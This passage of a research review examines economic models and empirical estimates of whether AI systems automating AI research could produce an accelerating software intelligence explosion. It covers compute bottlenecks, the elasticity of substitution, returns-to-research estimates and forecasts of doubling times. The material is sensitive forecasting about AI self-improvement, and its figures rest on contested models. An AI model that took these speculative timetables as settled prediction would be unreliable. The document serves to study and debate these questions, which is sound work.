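At $600 a day, 250 working days cost $150,000, a little under half the yearly pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed for a typical contributor. OpenAI's own cost is lower, because its list prices include a profit margin. But until recently, coding agents used too little computing to matter. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have been at most 1% at the start.

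### Combining people, experiments and agents

Cunningham and colleagues measure research input by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. The measure can cover agents as well as staff and experiments. The calculation requires logarithms because the inputs grow several-fold, and increases that large cannot simply be averaged.

Suppose a laboratory spends 30% of its research budget on staff, 60% on experimental compute and 10% on running AI agents. In one year it doubles its staff, triples its experimental compute and runs ten times as many agents.

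| Input | Share of spending | Growth in a year | Natural logarithm of growth | Share × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30% | 2-fold | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Experimental compute | 60% | 3-fold | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| AI agents | 10% | 10-fold | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| Research input | 100% | 3.0-fold | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Research input triples, since e^1.10 is about 3.0. Agents contribute a fifth of the growth but take a tenth of the budget. If staff took 60% of the budget and experiments 30%, research input would grow only 2.7-fold.

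Budget shares are the right weights only if an extra dollar brings the same progress whichever input the laboratory spends it on. A laboratory that minimizes the cost of its research reaches that point by moving money to whichever input brings more progress per dollar. An input that takes 60% of the budget then provides 60% of the gain from increasing every input by the same small percentage, so 1% more of it raises total research input by 0.6%.

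Real companies may not reach that point. Cunningham and colleagues reply that spending shares would still be useful evidence of what a company believes each input is worth. But a company may know what it wants and be unable to buy it. During a GPU shortage, for example, another dollar spent on chips might bring far more progress than another dollar spent on salaries, and the share of spending on chips would then understate their importance. A company that orders chips years ahead for its customers could have the opposite problem, with more computing than its researchers can use well.

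Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute both tripled each year, so the weights on each do not affect their result. They leave out agents because they lack the data. That was reasonable for 2024, the period their efficiency data covers, but it soon will not be at OpenAI's current rate of growth.

### How well one input can replace another

Spending shares describe the effect of small changes in either input. If AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips took over research, the number of researchers might rise a thousandfold while experimental compute stayed the same. The result would depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another.

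If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants the same amount of research at the lowest cost will use σ% more computing per researcher. When the relative price halves, computing per researcher rises fourfold if σ is 2, and computing takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is 0.5, computing per researcher rises only 1.4-fold and computing's share shrinks. If σ is 1, the share stays the same. Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

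A standard formula combines experimental compute, K, and the work of human or machine researchers, L, into research input, I:

I = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of computing. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows how much research input increases when L grows and K stays fixed, if both start at 1 and γ is one half.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers |
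|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | 2.9-fold | 7.5-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | No limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6-fold | 36-fold | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double research input. There is a limit for every σ below 1, but at 0.9 it is so high that progress could speed up enormously before the shortage of chips mattered much.

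*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this to a software feedback loop with fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r, the returns to research, is above 1, as in the simpler model without experiments. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when computing has half the weight and 3 when it has two thirds. If σ is below 1, research input has a limit, and progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think that is implausible, because a human team of constant size would then also make ever faster progress.

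### Evidence from image recognition

An early estimate for AI research was very close to 1. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, gathered data on 151 image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2021. They compared each network's performance with that of the baseline networks in its field, and examined how much of the improvement was explained by computing and by the researchers' skill.

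Skill is hard to observe, so they trained a separate neural network on about 49,000 machine learning papers. It condensed the authors' past publications, citations, grants and institutions into one number. The number was chosen to predict how often a new paper would be cited and the quality of the journal or conference that would accept it. It predicted citations and journal quality four to five times as well as common measures such as the number of earlier papers.

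In the simplest analysis, which pooled all the networks, 1% more computing was associated with 0.15% faster improvement, and 1% more skill with 0.28%. On these figures, a laboratory that minimised its costs would spend about a third of its budget on computing. Across all the analyses, this share ranged from 29 to 44%. American universities spend only about 6% of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment and software, and about 15% in physics.

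Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated σ directly, and nearly all their estimates were close to 1. But they used an approximation that is accurate only near 1, so their method is poorly suited to finding a value far from it. They also counted only the computing used to train each published network, not the trials that came before it. Their result therefore mostly concerns how far a larger training run can make up for less skilled researchers, and is weaker evidence on whether skilled researchers can manage with fewer trials.

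### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to wages, so the change in computing per employee should indicate σ.

They tried two models of what researchers need. In the compute model, the second input is FLOP. In the frontier-experiments model, it is the number of trials a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest AI models, which is research computing divided by the computing for a final training run. The distinction matters because the computing used in final runs grew faster than computing became cheaper. If the price of a FLOP halves while the final run grows fivefold, a full-size trial costs two and a half times as much.

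| Data | σ in the compute model | σ in the frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two main estimates of the elasticity of substitution have nearly opposite implications. An elasticity of 2.58 would mean that researchers and computing can easily replace each other. The other estimate, −0.10, is impossible in the theory because it is negative, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

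Both results reflect the same shift of spending from staff towards computing. In the compute model, laboratories spent more on computing as it got cheaper, which is what companies do when they can substitute one input for another. In the frontier-experiments model, laboratories spent more on frontier experiments even though these were getting more expensive, which suggests that the laboratories could not do without them.

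Whitfill and Wu say that their checks all led to similar conclusions, but two of them weaken the case for substitution. σ in the compute model falls to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculate computing prices differently. It is 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, but the standard error is about 0.7, so the true value could easily be below 1.

The data on research computing are the greatest weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they took estimates of the computing used to train each company's released models and divided them by three, because OpenAI had reportedly spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. Epoch AI's later analysis of the same spending implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs. The method uses only proportional changes, so an error in this ratio doesn't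 affect the results if it is the same every year. But if laboratories began running more or fewer experiments for each final run, both estimates could be wrong.

The frontier-experiments model is weakened most, because a fixed ratio means that the number of full-size experiments never changes. The computing for final runs also enters the calculation twice, once as an explanatory variable and once, divided by three, as part of the result to be explained. This partly explains why the model fits the data almost perfectly, so the close fit is little reason to believe the model.

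The compute model has a related problem. Its measure of research computing rises whenever a company trains a larger AI model, and companies did this for reasons besides price, such as the discovery that larger models worked much better. The compute model treats the whole increase as a response to cheaper chips, which could make its estimate of σ too high. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for such influences by using local wages to predict what laboratories paid, and got similar results, but this method cannot correct for growth in model size.

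The data on people are also rough. Employee counts include people who do no research, and for many years Whitfill and Wu had to piece together wages from job advertisements and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Would experiments hold machine researchers back?

People who expect a computing bottleneck argue that researchers eventually have to test their ideas, and that tests on small models can mislead. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which brought most of the measured gains in efficiency, save more computation in larger models. Laboratories' spending also suggests that experiments are valuable, since companies free to divide billions of dollars as they like use most of their research computing on work other than final runs.

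Evidence from small projects suggests the opposite. About half of the published innovations that Barnett studied used less computation than one modern GPU performs in a month, and a speedrun contestant said that ideas were scarcer than computing. But a speedrun test costs only 45 cents, so computing was not scarce there.

One way better researchers could save computing is by learning more from small trials. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a laboratory that can reliably predict how its largest models will behave from trials a thousandth of their size. It could run a thousand informative experiments with the computing needed for one at full size. They point out that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change whether progress accelerates, because it raises the limit on research input but does not remove it. To avoid the limit, machine researchers would have to keep getting better at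 prediction.

Researchers could also choose their experiments better. One speedrun contestant tried about 30 ideas to find one that worked. A researcher with perfect judgement would have tested only the one that worked, so better choices could have reduced the number of experiments by at most a factor of about 30 in that case. The actual reduction would be smaller, because no researcher has perfect judgement.

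Careful engineering would help too. Chips waste money when they wait for the next trial or run a faulty program, and agents that watch experiments day and night could reduce this waste. Denain and Wu assume that even final training runs reach only 15 to 35% of peak speed, so using the chips fully would multiply the computation by at most three to seven.

The most important reply is that when algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train a model of the same ability with half the computation. It can therefore run twice as many experiments on such models and twice as many machine researchers. In the formula for research input, K, L and I then all grow in proportion to A, whatever the value of σ. The bottleneck disappears, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

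Whether this happens depends on what the laboratory wants to learn. In the frontier-experiments model, the laboratory uses every gain in efficiency to train a more capable model, so its trials must also become more ambitious and their number stays the same. A laboratory could instead hold the ability of its test models constant for a while and run many more trials. That would work well for finding improvements that apply at any scale, but badly for finding those that show their value only in models larger than any the laboratory has tested. Improvements of the second kind have mattered most in the past.

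Machine researchers also need chips, so on fixed hardware every agent that a laboratory adds takes computing away from experiments, unless the agents come to need less computing each. Even with enough experiments, very large numbers of researchers may hinder one another. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a report by Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, who argues that standard models ignore how hard it is to divide research among ever more workers and combine the results. In those models, doubling the number of machine researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion.

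Newer theory has not settled whether researchers can replace computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many interdependent tasks, and assumes AI can do more of them as it improves. It covers only how AI replaces human thinking, and explicitly leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to test this by giving randomly chosen teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing. They admit that this would be expensive, and suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers might not be very informative, because few managers could distinguish between the effects of different elasticities of substitution (σ). With equal weights, doubling the researchers alone raises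 research input by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 47% if it is 2.6. The differences would be much easier to see with ten times as many researchers, which would multiply research input by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.6. No company could hire that many people for a test, but it could give some teams ten times as many AI agents while keeping their computing for experiments the same.

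## Estimating the returns to research from past data

Unless experiments limit it, a software feedback loop speeds up when r, the returns to research, is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Researchers have estimated r for six fields of software. Most of the estimates are above 1, but the one with the best data is 0.83, and most of the uncertainty ranges include 1.

### Four methods

Erdil and colleagues compare four ways to estimate r from the Jones law. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research input, which needs only two averages. This method fails when λ is small because progress then responds weakly to research input and may stay far from its long-run path for decades.

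Linear regression also uses the ups and downs within the period. Taking logarithms of the Jones law gives

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β log A + λ log I

This is a straight-line relationship, so standard statistical software can estimate β and λ from a series of measurements. The regression gives a high β if growth slows as the technology improves while research input stays level, and a high λ if growth speeds up whenever research input rises. The method fails when A stops rising or falls, as American productivity did between 1976 and 1983, because a growth rate of zero or less has no logarithm. Measuring growth over longer intervals would hide such a fall, but research input changes more within a long interval, which makes the equation less accurate.

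Maximum likelihood can cope with falls as well as sudden leaps. It starts from the exact solution of the Jones law:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I(t)^λ dt

The integral adds up research input, raised to the power λ, between the two dates. This total measures "research time", which passes faster in years with more research. Erdil and colleagues let the progress in each unit of research time vary at random, so they could calculate how probable the observed history would be for any values of β and λ. They then had a computer search for the values that made it most probable.

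This makes the best use of a long series if the assumed randomness is realistic. Many small, normally distributed steps are a realistic model of a country's productivity. Software, however, sometimes improves suddenly when someone finds a much better method. Normally distributed steps make such jumps almost impossible, so assuming them can bias the estimates of β and λ. For software, Erdil and colleagues used a family of distributions that allows rare, very large steps upward. Even a subtle change in how they added randomness could alter the estimates substantially.

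Bayesian updating can estimate r even from a single growth rate. Analysts start with a broad range of possible values, called a prior, and give more weight to the values that make the observed growth likely. This produces a range for r instead of a single figure. But with so little data, nobody can test whether the model fits, and the choice of prior affects the answer.

### Stockfish

Stockfish, a free chess program that anyone can help to improve, has unusually detailed records. Its developers regularly measure how many Elo points new versions gain. They have also measured how much stronger the program becomes with more computing time, so Erdil and colleagues could convert a gain of ΔE points into an efficiency gain of e^(ΔE/143). By this formula, gaining 99 points is equivalent to doubling the computing time, and gaining 200 points is equivalent to quadrupling it.

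This gave Erdil and colleagues 255 measurements of A since 2013. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the system developers use to try out proposed changes. Efficiency rose gradually for most of the period but jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

The maximum likelihood estimates were 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. Doubling the number of tests would therefore make progress about 31% faster at a given moment, and doubling the program's efficiency would make further progress about 28% slower. The ratio of λ to β gives an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The true r could easily be above 1, since 1 is little more than one standard error away.

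Efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year, so simple division would put r at 2.4, a very different answer.

A simplified calculation shows why this is too high. Suppose tests and efficiency both grew at these rates for ten years, compounded continuously, and progress followed the Jones law exactly, with the fitted values of λ and β. Efficiency would have risen about 245-fold. If the number of tests had stayed at its initial level, efficiency would still have risen about 97-fold, because many easy improvements were available early on. About five sixths of the doublings would have happened without growth in testing, but simple division attributes all of them to that growth. In the long run, tests growing 23% a year would sustain efficiency growth of only 19% a year.

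The Stockfish data also provide some evidence that research input affects progress. If the number of tests had no effect (λ = 0), a result this strong would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, with and without an effect of testing, and checked how well each version predicted the rest. The version with an effect made the later data about 16 times as probable as the version without one did. This is a modest advantage for 255 measurements, and they had chosen the split so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part.

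The direction of cause and effect is less certain. People may run more tests when the program is improving quickly, which would make testing look more effective than it is. The usual remedy is to find something that changes the number of tests but has no other influence on progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor but did not find one. A count of tests also leaves out the time developers spend thinking about what to try, so it measures experiments better than it measures labour.

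### Fields with one growth rate

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and the number of different authors who had published relevant papers. They used Bayesian updating with a very broad prior for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.027 to 37.5.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r by simple division | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
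| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error from rewards, and efficiency here means needing less experience to reach a given score. The computer vision figure is based on the computation needed for training. Neither measure exactly matches A in the feedback loop model.

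Using a single growth rate narrowed the range for r a great deal, but the medians are still fairly close to what simple division gives. An average over ten or twenty years cannot show whether progress was slowing, so it does little to prevent the error that simple division makes for Stockfish. If simple division overstated r as much in these fields as it did for Stockfish, the corrected values would be about 0.5 or 0.6 in every field except SAT solvers.

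The high figure for SAT solvers has a weak basis because Erdil and colleagues had no measured doubling time for these programs. They assumed two years, from the usual statement of Moore's law, because Fichte and colleagues had concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The simple estimates imply that the number of authors grew about 8% a year for SAT solvers and 7% for linear programming, so nearly all the difference in r between these two fields comes from the assumed speed of progress.

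The separate estimates of λ are also implausible. Their medians run from 1.3 to 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The ranges around these medians include values below 1. The ratio λ/β may be more reliable than λ or β alone.

Choosing which estimate to weight most takes judgement. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* favours the Stockfish estimate because its data are the best, and treats it as weak evidence against acceleration. Taking all five fields together, the paper still finds it very plausible that r is above 1 for software. But it cautions that if software progress depends on better hardware, progress might not accelerate on fixed machines even with r above 1.

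### The American economy

Estimates of r are much lower for the whole American economy than for software or semiconductors (about 5). Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues applied maximum likelihood to the same data and got about 0.25, which means doubling research would eventually raise productivity by only 19%. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year and research input grew 5.15%, and simply dividing the first rate by the second gives a similar result in this case, 0.27.

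Despite this agreement, the data cannot rule out that research input had no effect, which is a serious weakness. A test gave a p-value of 0.13, well above the usual limit of 0.05. Erdil and colleagues also refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, and in six of them λ was negative, which would mean that more research slowed progress. When they excluded those six, the estimate of r was 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. The estimate is therefore fairly precise if we assume that research matters, but the data give little support for that assumption.

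The 66 yearly observations provide little information for separating λ from β, because productivity and research input rose together for most of the period. If r is 0.25, then λ = 1 with β = 4 predicts almost the same steady growth as λ = 0.5 with β = 2. Only years when one series departed from the common trend can distinguish the two pairs, and there were few large departures. The correlation between the two series was 0.974. As a rule of thumb, such a correlation multiplies the effective number of observations for separating λ from β by 1 − 0.974², or 0.051, so the 66 observations are worth about 3.4 independent ones.

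Stockfish gave a clearer result partly because the number of tests varied more independently of the program's efficiency. Analysts have to take λ for the economy from other sources. A review by Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves, which Erdil and colleagues cite, found fairly strong diminishing returns to doing more research at once, which suggests that λ is well below 1.

Productivity is also harder to measure than the strength of a chess program. Economists infer it from the growth that labour, capital and education do not explain. For China between 1978 and 2004, one estimate of productivity growth is 3.6% a year, while another dataset implies growth close to zero. Dividing these two figures by the same growth in research would give very different values of r.

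Growth could still accelerate even if r for the economy is low. The threshold of 1 applies to software running on fixed hardware, but an economy can also invest its output in more machines. In a simple model by Erdil and colleagues, where research input grows with the stock of machines, growth accelerates if r + α exceeds 1. Here α (alpha) measures how strongly output responds to more capital. If machines could do nearly all work, α would be close to 1 and an r of 0.25 would be enough.

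### The case for an r above 1

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that r is probably above 1 for AI software today. They define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. If research grows exponentially at a steady rate, this gives the same value as the earlier definition, because cumulative research then grows at the same rate as yearly research.

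Eth and Davidson give more weight to computer vision than to chess because image recognition is closer to modern AI. This raises the starting point from 0.83 to 1.4. Epoch AI makes the opposite choice and favours data quality over relevance.

They also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Sherry and Thompson found a median improvement of 28% a year for very large problems. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which would make r about 4. Eth and Davidson advise readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate, since most programmers do not do research on algorithms.

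They think all these figures leave out important gains. Post-training can improve a model beyond the gains from better pretraining, and better algorithms can make AI systems more capable as well as cheaper. Each of these might as much as double r. Their best guess for r is therefore between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stays fixed.

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned this reasoning into a series of explicit adjustments in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). The table shows their estimate of r after each one.

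| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable AI systems | 2.8 |
| Add gains from post-training | 4 |
| Allow for no growth in experimental compute | 3 |
| Remove algorithms that researchers found only because hardware grew | 1.7 |
| Allow for harder progress as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2 for capability, based on small machine learning experiments that suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested about 2.5. They then multiplied by 9/16 to exclude algorithms that depended on larger hardware. Epoch AI had found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months, while Hernandez and Brown had found that it doubled every 16 months at a fixed accuracy. Finally, they assumed that software could become about ten billion times as efficient before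 reaching its limits, and that r would fall by the same amount with each tenfold gain, reaching zero at the limit.

Davidson and Houlden gave r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of it above 1. The result depends heavily on single judgements. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would give 0.6. They describe their whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

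The Jones law also needs support from other evidence, because nobody has observed AI research with a vastly larger workforce. Eth and Davidson point out that the cost of many products, such as solar panels, falls by about the same percentage each time total production doubles. They also cite the American economy, where growth stayed roughly steady while the number of researchers rose exponentially. Those trends fit the Jones law with both exponents above zero. But Erdil and colleagues show that a model in which research input has no effect fits the same productivity data almost as well, so those data add little support for the law.

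### Objections to the data

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the available data and models were too poor to settle the question. Ho had earlier been one of the three researchers behind the Stockfish estimate.

Ho and Whitfill also applied the Bayesian method to language models, using the number of papers on natural language processing and deep learning. The median r was higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, and the whole 90% range was above 1. Taken at face value, this is among the strongest results in favour of acceleration.

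They do not think it should be taken that way, because the count of papers leaves out ideas from other fields. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network and came largely from work on computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper would not solve the problem, since most did not contribute to language models.

Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated research input from OpenAI's staff and computing since late 2022. If r is the growth of efficiency divided by the weighted growth of the two inputs, then

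r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L)

where g_K is the growth of computing, g_L is the growth of staff and ε (epsilon) is computing's share of research spending. They used continuous growth rates of 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for computing and 0.85 for staff, and a share of 0.67. The denominator is 1.15, so r is 0.96.

The share hardly affects this result. r is 0.99 with Ho and Whitfill's lowest guess for the share, 0.59, and 0.93 with their highest, 0.75. The growth of efficiency matters much more. Ho's later best guess, made for Epoch AI, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year for all training, which would raise r to 2.0. The ends of his range, twofold and fiftyfold a year, would give 0.6 and 3.4.

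Data from one company also leave out research done elsewhere. OpenAI benefits from the work of universities, whose staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than its own. Including universities would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill could not correct for this because nobody knows how much computing academic researchers have used. They also note that university research may contribute less than its volume suggests, since a method that works in a small academic experiment may fail in a very large model.

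Measuring output by its average growth rate also causes problems, because it assumes that progress was constant, and the evidence for this is weak. Progress may have accelerated when reasoning models arrived, and an average over several years would hide this. If research input did not accelerate at the same time, a steady-growth formula would be wrong.

### Objections to the model

Even perfect data might give misleading predictions. Economists developed the Jones law for whole economies, in which productivity and the number of researchers grow a few percent a year. In a software feedback loop, research input might grow a thousandfold within a few years, and there is no historical evidence that the same equation would still hold.

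Philip Trammell has pointed out that research is difficult to divide among ever more workers, which is one reason to doubt the Jones law. Under that law, for any λ above zero, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the benefit of extra research at any moment depends on how advanced the software already is, so a sudden large increase in researchers has a limited effect until the software improves. This is more realistic, but the parameters are even harder to estimate.

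The model also includes the number of researchers but not their ability. Ho and Whitfill observe that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more intelligent one is worth. If greater intelligence is extremely valuable in research, r could be higher than the estimates. But if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have grown more slowly, which would lower r.

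The largest disagreement is over how much r falls if experimental compute stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that only about a third of r remains when σ is 1, which puts all their estimates for AI below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter to account for this. Replacing their reduction with Ho and Whitfill's would lower their final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results on whether researchers can replace computing do not show which reduction is closer to the truth.

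*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* argues that a formula for combining researchers and computing covers only a single period, and that better algorithms may make the same computing more productive in later periods. Analysts can include both effects by using the formula to calculate research input in each period and the Jones law to model progress over time.

### Experiments that could help

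Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data. They propose experiments that vary one factor at a time.

One experiment, much like the trial Cunningham and colleagues want, would assign computing budgets to researchers at random. This would avoid the main weakness of the American data, which is that research input rises in step with output. A second experiment would test whether algorithms found in small training runs still help in large ones.

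Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past progress came from better data. In a later experiment, Patel and Han gave a first answer for small models.

Better records of working time would help too. METR (2026) estimated the hours spent on the NanoGPT speedrun, which has a fixed target, so its estimates measure effort more directly than a count of papers does.

Historians of the field could do useful research without experiments by checking whether most improvements came from laboratories with a lot of computing power or from the same few people. The first pattern would suggest that computing power limits progress, and the second that talent does.

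The most informative experiments would also be the hardest to carry out, because testing whether an innovation works at the largest scale takes enough computing for a training run of that size, and very few organisations have it. Even an accurate measurement could lead to a wrong prediction if the Jones law does not hold for a much larger number of researchers.

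## Estimating how long a self-improvement step would take

The Jones law converts an estimate of r into a rough timetable for a software feedback loop. If one step is a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, A, typical estimates of r imply that each step takes only a few percent more or less time than the last. The timetable therefore depends at least as much on how fast progress is when AI systems take over the research as on r.

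### From r to the length of a step

When AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Doubling A multiplies this rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Since β = λ/r, the exponent β−λ equals λ(1/r − 1). Only r determines whether steps get shorter or longer, but λ affects how quickly their length changes.

The table compares three values of r. Davidson and Houlden's final estimate was 1.2, and the Stockfish data gave 0.83. All three cases use Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6. In each case, the first doubling takes eight months, which is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for language-model pretraining.

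| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 months | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Second | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Third | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Fifth | 6.1 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Tenth | 4.3 | 8.0 | 17.2 |
| Time for all ten | 5.0 years | 6.7 years | 10.1 years |

Each step is about 7% shorter than the last if r is 1.2 and 9% longer if r is 0.83. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and they take twice as long when r is 0.83 as when it is 1.2. If r stayed at 1.2, A would become infinite after about ten years. A smaller λ makes the length of the steps change more slowly. With the λ of 0.39 from the Stockfish data, each step would be 6% longer than the last instead of 9%.

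It would be hard to tell early on which case was happening. The first three doublings take 22 months if r is 1.2 and 26 months if r is 0.83, while Ho and colleagues' uncertainty range for a single doubling was 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds randomness to the Jones law to study how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady growth. It opens with a cautionary example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade.

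### The initial speed-up

AI systems that could do all the research would probably far outnumber human researchers, so progress might speed up as soon as they started work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers OpenAI's computers could run. The company can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing these numbers gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than current ones.

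Multiplying the number of researchers would not speed up research by nearly as much. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden considered replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They gave researchers and experimental compute equal weight, so thinking 30 times as fast would multiply the pace of research by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers would multiply it by 30^0.3, or 2.8, because the exponent is also multiplied by λ = 0.6 to account for duplicated work. Together, these changes would make progress about 15 times as fast.

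Davidson and Houlden also used surveys of AI researchers, which implied that software would improve 10 to 28 times as fast. They chose a median estimate of 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32. Their median was lower than the survey figures partly because less capable AI systems would already have found many of the easiest improvements.

An eightfold speed-up cuts the first step in the table from eight months to one, and every later step by the same proportion. Ten doublings then take seven and a half months if r is 1.2 and 15 months if r is 0.83. Steps still get shorter in the first case and longer in the second.

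Slowing progress could nevertheless bring very large changes. With r at 0.83, software efficiency would have to double about 24 times before the pace fell back to one doubling every eight months. Those doublings would take six and a half years, compared with 16 years at the original pace. They would make software more than ten million times as efficient, which may not be possible.

### Forecasts for software alone

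Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, each with values drawn from their ranges for the speed-up, r, λ and the limits of software. They assumed that software had recently doubled every three months. That rate is much faster than the pretraining estimates because it includes post-training and counts a more capable AI system as a larger number of researchers. With their median values, the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts 11 days. Each of the next few is about 3% shorter than the last, rather than 7%, because the fixed supply of experimental compute halves the effect of extra researchers.

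They give their results in years of AI progress at the recent rate, and assume that better software produced half of that progress. Three years of progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvements.

| Progress | Chance of happening within a year | Chance of happening within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

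The results for a full year depend almost entirely on the assumed initial speed-up. If the pace jumped and then stayed constant, three years of progress in one year would require at least a sixfold speed-up, and ten years of progress would require at least a twentyfold one. Under Davidson and Houlden's range of initial speed-ups, the probabilities of these are 60% and 17%, nearly the same as their one-year results. Acceleration after the initial jump matters more for the four-month results. At a constant pace, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be only 21%, and ten years of progress would be impossible.

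Chan and colleagues made a simpler calculation with no initial speed-up. They took λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, and started with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

The implausibly high λ accounts for much of this speed. With λ = 0.6 and the same r of about 1.4, each step takes 89% as long as the last, and the pace takes just over three years to increase tenfold. Software would have to become about a million times as efficient along the way, compared with 360 times in the original calculation. Data that determine r well but λ poorly therefore leave the timetable very uncertain.

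### Forecasts that include hardware

AI systems could also improve chips, which would let more of them work on both chips and software. If the same AI researchers work in both fields and their number is proportional to software efficiency times hardware performance, the Jones law predicts acceleration when the two values of r add up to more than 1. If r is 0.83 for software, it would have to be above 0.17 for hardware. The estimates for chips were around 5, although they come from decades when companies also kept increasing their spending on factories.

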